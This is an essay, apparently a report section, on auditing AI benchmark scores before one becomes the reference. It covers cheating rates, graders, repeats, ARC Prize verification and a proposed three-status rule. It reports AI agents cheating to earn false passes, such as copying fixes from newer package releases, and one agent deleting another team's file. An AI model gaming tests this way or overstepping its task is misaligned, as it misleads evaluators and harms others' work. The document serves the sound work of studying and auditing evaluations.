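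Even if the figures are right, comparing 13 hours with 12 would be unfair, because cheating counts as success for one model but not the other. A ranking needs to score cheating the same way for every model. The one-hour difference is also far too small to matter with confidence intervals as wide as METR's.

Treating every model the same way wouldn't make an unaudited ranking fair, since some models cheat far more than others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates below for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами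 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The last column is a hypothetical example in which every model would pass 50% of some benchmark without cheating, cheats at Gray Swan's rate on the tasks it would otherwise fail, and passes each time it cheats.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Unaudited score if the honest score is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 52% |
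| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 59% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 81% |

Six equally capable models would appear to be up to 31 points apart. Much less cheating than Gemini 3.8 Flash's can reverse a ranking. On the same assumptions, a model with an honest score of 60% and Astra's cheating rate would score 60.3%, while one with an honest score of 55% and Hydrogen's cheating rate would score 63.4%.

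The real effect on most benchmarks is probably smaller. Some of what Gray Swan counts as cheating would not earn a false pass on other benchmarks. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was told to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Trying to cheat would also give a model no advantage on a benchmark without loopholes.

An evaluator also can't correct a score by looking up the model's rate in the tracker, because the rate depends on the tasks and the scaffold. It can also differ a lot between models from the same developer, as it does between Neon and Hydrogen. For a model like Astra, though, how flagged runs are scored may hardly matter. If 0.8% of runs are flagged passes, the three scores are within 0.8 points of one another.

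### When no figure should be the reference

If an evaluator publishes $N$, $s$ and $c$, readers can calculate all three scores and see whether the choice between them matters. The choice hardly matters if $c/N$ is smaller than the ordinary margin of error, and the score that counts flagged runs as failures can then serve as the reference. With 200 runs and a score of 65%, the 95% margin is about 6.6 points either way, assuming the runs are independent. Four flagged passes would change the score by 2 points, well within that margin, while the 30 in the example change it by 15.

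A spread that wide may still be acceptable if the other evaluators' scores are low enough. If the next best score is a sound 60%, the evaluator's result is higher however the flagged runs are scored, and 65% is the better lower bound. If the next best is 70%, the evaluator leads with 76.5% or 80% but trails with 65%. In that case, none of the three figures should become the reference until someone closes the loophole and reruns the test. The same applies, regardless of the other scores, if flagged runs leave no honest attempts on the tasks that determine the result, as happened with several of Sol's long tasks.

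The range can still be useful for a safety decision. Suppose a company will add safeguards if a model can pass 90% of the tasks. The model in the example reaches only 80% even if every flagged run counts as a pass, so the 30 disputed runs don't affect the decision, although better elicitation still might. If the threshold is 70%, the runs do matter, and using the 65% score to justify leaving out the safeguards would be a mistake, because the model might have solved some of the flagged tasks honestly.

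## Having someone else repeat the result

A second evaluator who repeats a test may find a fault that the first one missed, but the repeat checks only the parts of the test that the second evaluator changes. If both evaluators use the same lenient grader, both will pass the same wrong answers, so their agreement is no evidence that the grader is sound.

### Five kinds of repeat

In the smallest repeat, the first evaluator shares its saved outputs, and a second evaluator runs the same grader on them and recalculates the score, with no new attempts by the model. This exposes wrong totals, missing runs and mistakes in the analysis. Epoch AI publishes logs for most of the tests it runs, showing every exchange with the model and how each answer scored. For FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private, outsiders can see the logs for only ten public problems.

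Running the model again in the same harness shows whether the first score came from a lucky or hand-picked run. The two scores will rarely match exactly. In the earlier example with a fixed set of 200 tasks, each score had a standard error of 1.6 points, so the gap between two such scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the scores differ only by chance, the gap will be below about 4.4 points 95% of the time, so a repeat that scores 3 points lower is consistent with the first result.

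The second evaluator also has to know which result to repeat, and published scores can change. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the announcement first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, then 78% about three hours later, and 83% the next day. These figures fit a test of 41 problems, each worth 2.4 points, so the first drop was four problems. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model checkpoint, scaffold and run. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its version of ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy, so no outsider could have repeated it.

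In a stronger repeat, the second evaluator builds a harness without using the first evaluator's code. This can expose bugs in the original harness and answers that the original scaffold gave the model. For instance, the worked examples in τ-bench's official agent included test tasks, which an independent harness would have avoided.

A different grader can expose false passes that every rerun with the old grader would repeat, often without new attempts. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers, and five model configurations gained a pass. The other fault was in the problem statement. The models had been answering the wrong question, so Epoch AI had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%, and only two configurations solved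 it.

New or private tasks make the strongest repeat, and the only one of the five that can expose contamination, because the others all reuse tasks the model may have seen in training. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, keeps some of its tasks hidden for this purpose. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compares results on the public and hidden tasks of the first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1:

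| Entry | Public tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, winner of an earlier competition | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |

The top two entries have nearly equal scores on the public tasks, but one scored more than twice as high as the other on the hidden tasks. ARC Prize considers the public tasks somewhat easier, so a small drop on the hidden tasks is normal. A 22-point drop suggests that icecuber's method fitted the public tasks too closely.

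Repeating the test with new tasks can still reproduce a grading fault if the grader is of the same kind. The table lists what each kind of repeat can do if nothing else changes.

| Repeat | Contamination | Lenient grader | Leaked answers | Harness or analysis mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same grader on saved outputs | Reproduces | Reproduces | Reproduces | Exposes wrong totals and missing runs |
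| New attempts in the same harness | Reproduces | Reproduces | Mostly reproduces | Exposes a lucky or hand-picked run, reproduces bugs |
| Independent harness | Reproduces | Reproduces if the grader is shared | Exposes leaks from the scaffold, reproduces leaks from the web if it stays open | Exposes |
| Different grader | Reproduces | Exposes, unless both graders have the same fault | Reproduces | Reproduces |
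| New or private tasks | Exposes | Reproduces if the grading method is the same | Exposes answers to the old tasks, reproduces leaks built into the setup | Reproduces |

A second evaluator can change several of these parts at once. If the score is still 71% with a new harness, a new grader and new tasks, hardly any error could have gone undetected. But if the score falls to 55%, nobody can tell which change lowered it, or whether the new tasks were simply harder.

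### When the second score is lower

In the notation used earlier, where $u$ is the shortfall from imperfect elicitation, $f$ the share of false passes and $\varepsilon$ luck, the gap between two evaluators on the same tasks is

$$s_1 - s_2 = (u_2 - u_1) + (f_1 - f_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

If the first evaluator reports 71% and the second reports 55%, the 16-point gap could come entirely from false passes in the first score, entirely from weaker elicitation by the second evaluator, or from both.

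Weak elicitation can still lower a score substantially. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, and its score compares the number of moves a model needs with the number people need. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. With this version, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

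The programming interface used to reach the model can matter as much. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. An independent evaluator who used the standard interface would have got a much lower score even if the developer's score was correct.

The way to tell false passes from weak elicitation is to give the second evaluator the first one's exact setup, including the code, prompts, model version, provider and limits. If the second evaluator still gets 55%, better elicitation can't explain the gap, because both are now using the same elicitation. The first evaluator probably did something they didn't report, such as retrying failed tasks, or made a mistake in the analysis. If the copy gives 71%, the cause is in the setup, and the second evaluator can look for it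 by removing one suspected part at a time. The results might look like this:

| Invented test | Score |
|---|---|
| Second evaluator's own setup | 55% |
| Exact copy of the first evaluator's setup | 71% |
| Copy with the second evaluator's prompt | 70% |
| Copy with a smaller token budget | 69% |
| Copy with web access closed | 58% |

Here web access accounts for 13 of the 16 points. Removing a part shows how much it contributes but not whether the contribution is legitimate, so someone still has to read the transcripts to find out whether the agent used the web to copy answers or to read documentation. OpenAI's 25-point gain looks like better elicitation, because a model that remembers its own earlier reasoning in a game has received no answer from outside.

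Two parts can also depend on each other. If an agent needs both web access and a large token budget to find an answer, removing either one removes the whole gain, so the separate effects add up to more than the score gap. With two suspected parts, the evaluator should test all four combinations. OpenAI published scores for only two, one with neither setting changed and one with both changed, so outsiders can't tell how much either setting contributed.

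A company that won't share its scaffold can instead run the second evaluator's setup and see whether it gets the same low score. OpenAI ran the official ARC-AGI-3 harness before changing it, which showed that ARC Prize's low score didn't come from a mistake in running the test.

A second evaluator's low score is more convincing if they have shown that their setup works on other benchmarks. Before testing DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI checked on public benchmarks that the model did as well on the hosting company Fireworks as on DeepSeek's own service. Fireworks still returned many errors, so Epoch AI drew a random sample of 100 problems and retried each one until it finished. Sampling made the score less precise, but retrying kept Fireworks' errors from counting as the model's failures.

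### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the private reasoning between moves and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these:

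| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize ran both tests itself, on hidden games, and the adapter raised the score at every effort level. This is evidence against an upward error in the 99.9% score, which an outsider might well have suspected after seeing only that score and the 62.7%. The one weak point is that ARC Prize can't read the reasoning the adapter carries over, so a reviewer has to judge the run by its moves and visible notes.

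ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, because the standard harness compares models under identical conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. Other people don't always keep the labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still far above Sol's score.

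### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rivals solved around 2%. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI tested the publicly released o3 the following April and got about 10%.

Epoch AI, which took no part in OpenAI's test, offered three possible explanations for the gap: OpenAI may have used a more powerful internal scaffold, allowed more computation, or tested a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290, but this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenAI's score of more than 25% means the model solved more than 45 of the 180 problems. If the larger set included all 180, the same model in the same setup would have scored about 16% on it even if it had failed every added problem.

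According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, had less computation available, and was tuned for chat and other products. On the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the preview had scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. High effort was perhaps the fairest comparison with the preview, but at that setting the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first.

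Contamination was harder to assess from outside. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 main problems and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problem statements. Having access to the solutions doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, and Epoch AI's lower score doesn't show whether it did, because that score came from a different model.

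So the April result didn't show that the December score was wrong, and it wasn't a sign of weak testing by Epoch AI. To check the December score, Epoch AI would have needed the preview model and OpenAI's scaffold. That score was still a bad reference for the released o3, since nobody outside OpenAI could use the model and setup that had produced it.

### Governments testing together

The three joint exercises that government AI safety institutes ran in 2024 and 2025 mainly compared ways of testing rather than repeating results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first as a proof of concept. It was meant to clarify how countries could best test a model together, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. By the third, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, the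 participants were aligning their methods for testing agents, as UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* explains. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Exercises like these can still reveal that two evaluators would grade the same work differently, though they don't confirm a particular high score. After a joint test with nine other members, Singapore AISI noted that automated and human graders can disagree because they understand a task or its context differently. Institutes that settle such disagreements in advance will find it easier to interpret a gap between their scores later.

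In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In their tests, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32% on the 41-task ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and all 32 in one of ten attempts.

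Two institutes published these figures jointly, so readers can't compare separate measurements. Working together probably helped them catch mistakes, since each could check the other's methods, but it doesn't protect against a fault in a harness or grader that they shared. The institutes also ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone and gave that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models.

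In its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and model providers submit models (NIST, 2026). NIST runs the tests in a closed environment with the same data and scoring for everyone, then publishes the results with their uncertainties. This removes most of the risk of contamination and prevents developers from choosing the best of several runs.

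AITE is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, on quantum-dot devices (641 trials), variations in the human genome (10,000) and public safety events in images (3,000). The only model listed is "Example Model 1". None of the three tests could confirm a high score for repairing software, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. A blind repeat of a coding score would need private coding tasks of similar difficulty.

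### How ARC Prize checks a record

ARC Prize has detailed public rules for confirming scores. Its *Verified* programme accepts only results on hidden tasks. ARC Prize explained at the launch that this was because scores reported by developers or third parties often use different data and prompts. It tests leading commercial models itself and, for open-source systems, repeats exceptional results chosen from a community leaderboard.

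A developer who wants ARC Prize to verify such a result must publish the full solution, not just downloadable weights. ARC Prize then reviews the code for rule violations and calls to unknown outside services. The system must start with one click from a notebook on Kaggle, a data science platform, and finish within 12 hours. ARC Prize swaps in the hidden tasks and runs the system.

An ARC-AGI score is accepted only if the public and hidden results are close enough. The permitted gap is 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, because the difference in difficulty between public and hidden tasks varies by version. On ARC-AGI-1, icecuber's 22-point gap would fail and Claude 3.5's 7-point gap would pass.

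ARC Prize runs the developer's own code, not an independently built harness, so bugs in that code can survive unless the review finds them. Testing on hidden tasks can reveal contamination and leaked answers to the public tasks, and the new run can reveal a hand-picked score. The hidden tasks don't stay secret forever, because testing a commercial model means sending them to the company's servers. To limit leaks, ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to keep the data, turns off web search, and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between public and hidden scores, since a shrinking gap can mean that the hidden tasks have leaked. Close agreement between the two scores therefore becomes weaker evidence as a set of tasks gets older.

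Each published score comes from a single run, which prevents anyone from picking the best of several but leaves the score subject to chance. An academic panel reviews the testing policy but doesn't check every result.

Donations fund the tests, and some come from AI companies whose models ARC Prize evaluates. The rules give donors no access to hidden tasks and no say over results, and staff or board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. For open-source systems, ARC Prize reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score it verifies. The policy caps a run at $10,000, but the Astra runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each at retail prices. The twelve runs, covering six effort levels in both harnesses, cost nearly $360,000 in total, and few independent evaluators could afford to repeat them.

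ARC Prize doesn't verify a score that falls outside the permitted gap, but this doesn't necessarily mean the developer did anything wrong. If ARC Prize suspects that someone targeted the hidden tasks or manipulated a result, it investigates, and its board recommends a response with advice from the academic panel. ARC Prize can remove the score, announce publicly that the result was invalid, and ban the developer from future tests, permanently if necessary.

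## What to require before a high score becomes the reference

ARC Prize can refuse to list a score because it runs the benchmark and holds the hidden tasks. Few benchmarks have an organization with that control, so most evaluators rely on general guidance about how to run a test and report the result. None of the main guidance documents seems to set a condition specifically for a score that people will use to judge other evaluators.

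### What the published guidance asks for

The American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026. CAISI wrote this set of voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a review by Princeton researchers, mentions its advice on debugging, statistical uncertainty, publishing results for each task and qualifying claims. The draft lists the release of transcripts only as an "emerging practice". The researchers wanted NIST to treat it as a prerequisite for evaluating the safety of agents, and warned that a single run can greatly overestimate performance.

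NIST took comments until 31 March and doesn't seem to have published a final version. Its newer draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came out in November, but it covers uplift studies, a different kind of test that measures how much a model helps people do a task.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the most practical of these documents. Besides the settings and run labels mentioned earlier, it says evaluators should keep full logs, including those of any language model that graded the attempts. It warns that models may cheat and recommends automated scanners. But it tells evaluators to read "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs", and to compare their scores with developer-reported ones to catch hosts that serve a degraded model. Both checks mostly catch faults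 that lower a score. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no advice on what to do with an outlier from a properly run test.

According to a footnote in the same document, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Safety and Security Chapter, Appendix 3). Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, which is what evaluators need to show when a high score is suspicious. External validity means, roughly, that the result carries over to real conditions. Reproducibility is less helpful, because a score inflated by contamination or a lenient grader is reproducible too. The requirements are the same whether or not anyone else will rely on the score.

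Ganhotra proposes a stricter norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include how the benchmark was reviewed and what was removed, any hidden requirements in its tests, any steps taken to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a second score on that part. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing the benchmark's contents. These requirements mostly concern the benchmark, though, so an audit trail probably wouldn't reveal a mistake specific to one evaluator, such as using a harness that retries failed tasks.

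### A proposed rule with three statuses

The rule below is a proposal, not an existing standard. It combines this guidance with checks that CAISI, METR, ARC Prize and others already use.

| Status | Evidence needed | What the score can be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Model and benchmark versions, scaffold, settings, web access, and number of tasks and attempts | Citing as one evaluator's result |
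| Provisional | Run counts that add up, a null agent that scores zero or at the guessing rate, a scan of all passes, a human-read sample of a size fixed in advance, and the number of flagged passes | Comparing with other scores, and prompting others to check their setups |
| Accepted | Outside review of the transcripts, a rerun with any known loophole closed, a repeat by someone else with a different harness and grader, and an explanation of the gap | Judging other evaluators' results under the stated settings |

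Any score proposed as the reference has to meet these conditions, even if it is not the highest. Otherwise, a lower score would become the reference by default whenever a high one failed its audit.

Few benchmarks have private tasks to test for contamination, so a score can be accepted without that test if it is labelled "contamination not checked". The score is still useful for checking other evaluators' setups, but it shouldn't count as a lower bound on ability until someone has tested the model on new tasks.

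A provisional status lets evaluators publish early. UK AISI and CAISI did something similar when they called their July assessment of Kimi K3 "preliminary". The status should expire, perhaps after three months, because otherwise a provisional score that nobody checks would become the reference through repetition.

The benchmark's maintainers are well placed to assign the status because they already investigate submissions on leaderboards such as Terminal-Bench's. If they submitted the winning score themselves, someone else should decide.

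If an accepted score turns out to be wrong, the maintainers should withdraw it publicly, give the reason and any corrected figure, and notify the people who relied on it. To do this, they need a contact list that anyone who adopts the score could join. An organisation like the Center for AI Safety would need such a notice. It had added SWE-Bench Pro to its public dashboard as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability, and OpenAI later judged about 30% of the tasks broken.

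The most important recipients are evaluators who changed something to match the withdrawn score, because their results will otherwise continue to support the error.

### Applying the rule to scores of 61, 64, 66 and 82

Suppose evaluators A, B, C and D test one model on the same 500 tasks and report 61%, 64%, 66% and 82%. All four start as reported scores, and none is the reference yet.

D publishes the settings, which include a new scaffold, a larger token budget than the others used, and web access limited to package sites. D graded all 500 tasks once, and a null agent scores zero. C shares task-by-task results, which show that 310 tasks passed in both evaluators' runs, another 100 passed only in D's, and another 20 passed only in C's.

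D would lose its lead over C if 80 of its 410 passes (19.5%) were false. By the sample-size formula for transcript review, 26 clean transcripts would rule that out even if reviewers caught only 60% of false passes. But when reviewers read all 100 passes that only D got, they found 24 in which the agent had copied the fix from a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair. They then read a random 62 of the 310 shared passes and found 2 more.

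With the 26 confirmed cases counted as failures, D's score is 384/500, or 76.8%. The unread shared passes probably contain a few more. The reviewers found two cases in the 62 shared passes they read. Assuming they missed none, this result is consistent with up to about 31 in all 310, which would lower the score to 71%. Even 71% is above C's 66%, so D's result becomes provisional, and D publishes both figures.

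D then restricts the package sites to older versions, reruns every task and scores 76%. B runs D's scaffold in a separate harness with a different grader and gets 75%. On 200 new private tasks, D's scaffold beats C's by 11 points, so memory of the old tasks doesn't explain the lead. The maintainers accept 76% as the reference for that scaffold, budget and web policy. D's original 82% was 6 points too high, but D had also found a setup 10 points better than anyone else's. Averaging the four scores, which gives 68%, would have hidden both the error and the improvement.

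If the rerun had given 67%, nearly all of D's lead would have come from copied fixes, and the remaining one-point gap between D and C would not have been meaningful. If D had refused to share the records with anyone, the 82% would have remained a reported score. C's 66% could then have become the reference after passing the same checks, with a note that D had reported a higher score.

### How sure is sure enough

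No audit makes a score certain, so the maintainers need to know when to stop checking. Let $p$ be the probability that the score is genuine, $L_a$ the loss from accepting an error, and $L_r$ the loss from rejecting a genuine score. Accepting has an expected loss of $(1-p)L_a$, and rejecting has an expected loss of $pL_r$. Accepting is better when

$$p > \frac{L_a}{L_a + L_r}$$

Only the ratio of the two losses matters. The table applies the rule to the earlier Bayesian example, in which a 15-point lead had a 66% chance of being genuine before an audit and an 88% chance after passing one.

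| Loss from accepting an error, compared with rejecting a genuine score | Probability needed | Before the audit (66%) | After passing it (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% | Accept | Accept |
| Equal | 50% | Accept | Accept |
| 3 times as large | 75% | Don't accept yet | Accept |
| 10 times as large | 91% | Don't accept yet | Don't accept yet |

In the last row, a successful repeat by another evaluator could settle whether the lead is genuine. If such repeats succeed for 90% of genuine leads and 15% of the others, one success multiplies the odds by 6 and raises the probability from 88% to about 98%. This assumes the repeat and the audit don't miss the same problems.

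Accepting a wrong score as the reference is probably worse than holding back a genuine one, since it distorts how people read every other result. Leaving a genuine score provisional for another month mostly delays other people's adoption of a better scaffold. Treating the first mistake as about three times as bad as the second seems reasonable, though that is a guess, and the ratio would be lower if many evaluators were badly underestimating the model.

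### Acting on a dangerous score before the audit

Now suppose the benchmark measures the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 75%. Three evaluators' scores are below that threshold, and D's unaudited score of 82% is above it.

Some people would add the safeguards immediately. The same formula applies to that decision, but $L_a$ is now the loss from adding safeguards that the model didn't need, and $L_r$ is the harm from leaving a dangerous model without them. If $L_r$ is 20 times $L_a$, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A score with a 66% chance of being genuine is far above that, and even a score that had failed its audit, with an 11% chance of being genuine, would be enough to justify the safeguards.

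That last result is also the best argument for waiting. If a failed audit doesn't change the decision, any evaluator's mistake can trigger safeguards. With the ten evaluators in the earlier example, there is a 40% chance that at least one score is badly wrong. Safeguards also block legitimate users, including people who defend networks, and a series of false alarms would make people more likely to ignore the next real one. So people who favor waiting can reasonably deny that the ratio is 20.

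They can also argue that an audit takes two weeks, so waiting risks only two weeks of harm. If the harm would build up evenly over a year, that is 1/26 of the total, which lowers the ratio from 20 to about 0.8 and raises the threshold from 5% to 57%. But this argument works only if all the losses from acting come immediately, as they might if the developer had to cancel a product. Temporary safeguards cause only two weeks of inconvenience, which is also 1/26 of a year's, so the ratio returns to 20. The argument also fails if the harm can't be undone, for example because the developer has published the model's weights, since the harm from waiting is then not limited to two weeks.

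The disagreement is partly about facts the two sides could settle, such as how long the audit will take and whether the developer can reverse the measure. The case for acting before the audit is finished is strong for temporary safeguards, or for delaying the release of a model that isn't out yet. It makes more sense to finish the audit first if the measures are permanent and expensive.

Acting on a score and making it the reference are separate decisions, each with its own possible losses. The developer can add safeguards today because D might be right, without anyone having to accept the 82%. A, B and C can keep their lower results and don't have to explain them until someone has checked D's.

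### Would auditing high scores push results down?

An audit that looks only for false passes can only lower a score. Suppose that 34 of D's 410 passes were false, and the grader had also rejected correct work on 15 of the 90 failed tasks. Reviewers who read only the passes would correct the score to 75.2%, but they would get 78.2% if they read the failures too. If every new record were audited only for false passes, models would look weaker than they are, which is a serious fault in a safety test.

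Reviewers are justified in checking passes more thoroughly than failures, because people picked the score out for being the highest, and that selection favours upward errors. But reviewers should also read a sample of failed attempts, correct errors in both directions, and apply the same corrections to A, B and C. They should write down the rules before they know which evaluator will gain. The International Network already describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their method before collecting data, as best practice.

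### Rivals who choose what to audit

Companies have an incentive to audit benchmarks on which a competitor does well. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that people accused OpenAI of acting on this incentive in July 2026, complaining that it had promoted SWE-Bench Pro for months and rejected it as soon as Grok 4.5 overtook GPT-5.5.

The dates are close. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 that day. OpenAI published its post about the benchmark the same day, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, which adds that OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6 Sol that Thursday, 9 July.

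However, OpenAI is very unlikely to have done the audit in response to the release. It first ran an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then examined each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Grok 4.5 also wasn't leading the benchmark. Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists it at 64.7%, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 80.4%. OpenAI had also put a warning about memorisation next to the score of its own model, GPT-5.5, in April. It may still have chosen the publication date with Grok in mind, as no public information rules that out.

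The finding that many tasks are broken looks sound. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes one person's separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That figure is lower partly because it leaves out tests that are too lenient. The engineers' findings give little reason to doubt Grok's score, because they named lenient tests as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and most of the other faults make correct work fail.

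As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate any model's score without the broken tasks. Publishing the verdicts would have answered OpenAI's critics, because anyone could have checked within minutes whether the audit had favoured OpenAI's models.

Rivals are often the people most motivated to find a fault, and their audits can be correct. The rule should therefore let anyone submit evidence, but it should commit in advance to auditing every candidate for the reference, whoever built the model. The auditor should name the faulty tasks and rescore every model, including any the auditor built. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Auditors and the developer's competitors should do the same.

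### Confidential transcripts and outside access

Public transcripts make errors much easier to find. CAISI notes that once people discovered agents could read later fixes in SWE-bench's version histories, they could check the posted transcripts to see which leaderboard results this had affected. But a transcript may contain a working cyberattack, a company's private code or secret benchmark questions, and publishing it would then do more harm than a wrong score.

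Someone other than the evaluator can still see the evidence. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the full details to fix problems. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks or, if that is impossible, the configuration and the review method.

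Under the proposed rule, a score can therefore be accepted without public transcripts if a named outsider has read a sample of them. The outsider should choose the sample, because the evaluator could leave out embarrassing runs. The public statement should include how many passes the outsider read, how many of those were illegitimate, and what the evaluator withheld. A score published with only a description of the review method would qualify only for provisional status.

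Outsiders gained much better access to two leading developers in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

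Under arrangements like these, reviewers could audit a developer's own high score because they are already inside the company. But access alone proves nothing, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An assessor may spend months at a company without opening the transcripts behind a benchmark score, and the agreed scope may not include them. The text of an exploit can be redacted without harming the audit, but redacting the number of flagged passes would make the audit useless.

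### Who pays

An academic group with one graduate student can't commission a second harness and 200 private tasks. The International Network acknowledges that which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize is an open question. If the rule barred scores from these evaluators, large companies would set every reference.

The checks that take the least time and money are among the most informative. Comparing the number of planned and graded runs takes minutes, running a null agent costs almost nothing, and D's 16-point lead required only 26 clean transcripts. Smaller leads require reading more transcripts, but they also matter less. Publishing a reported score requires only a description of the test, so a lack of money need not stop any evaluator from publishing one.

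The expensive steps are needed only when someone wants to use the score to judge others, and whoever wants this should help pay for them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises relevant advice from INESIA, the French evaluation institute. Evaluators with limited resources should first ask what decision the work will inform and which results would change it. They should then start with light testing and go deeper only if that finds something.

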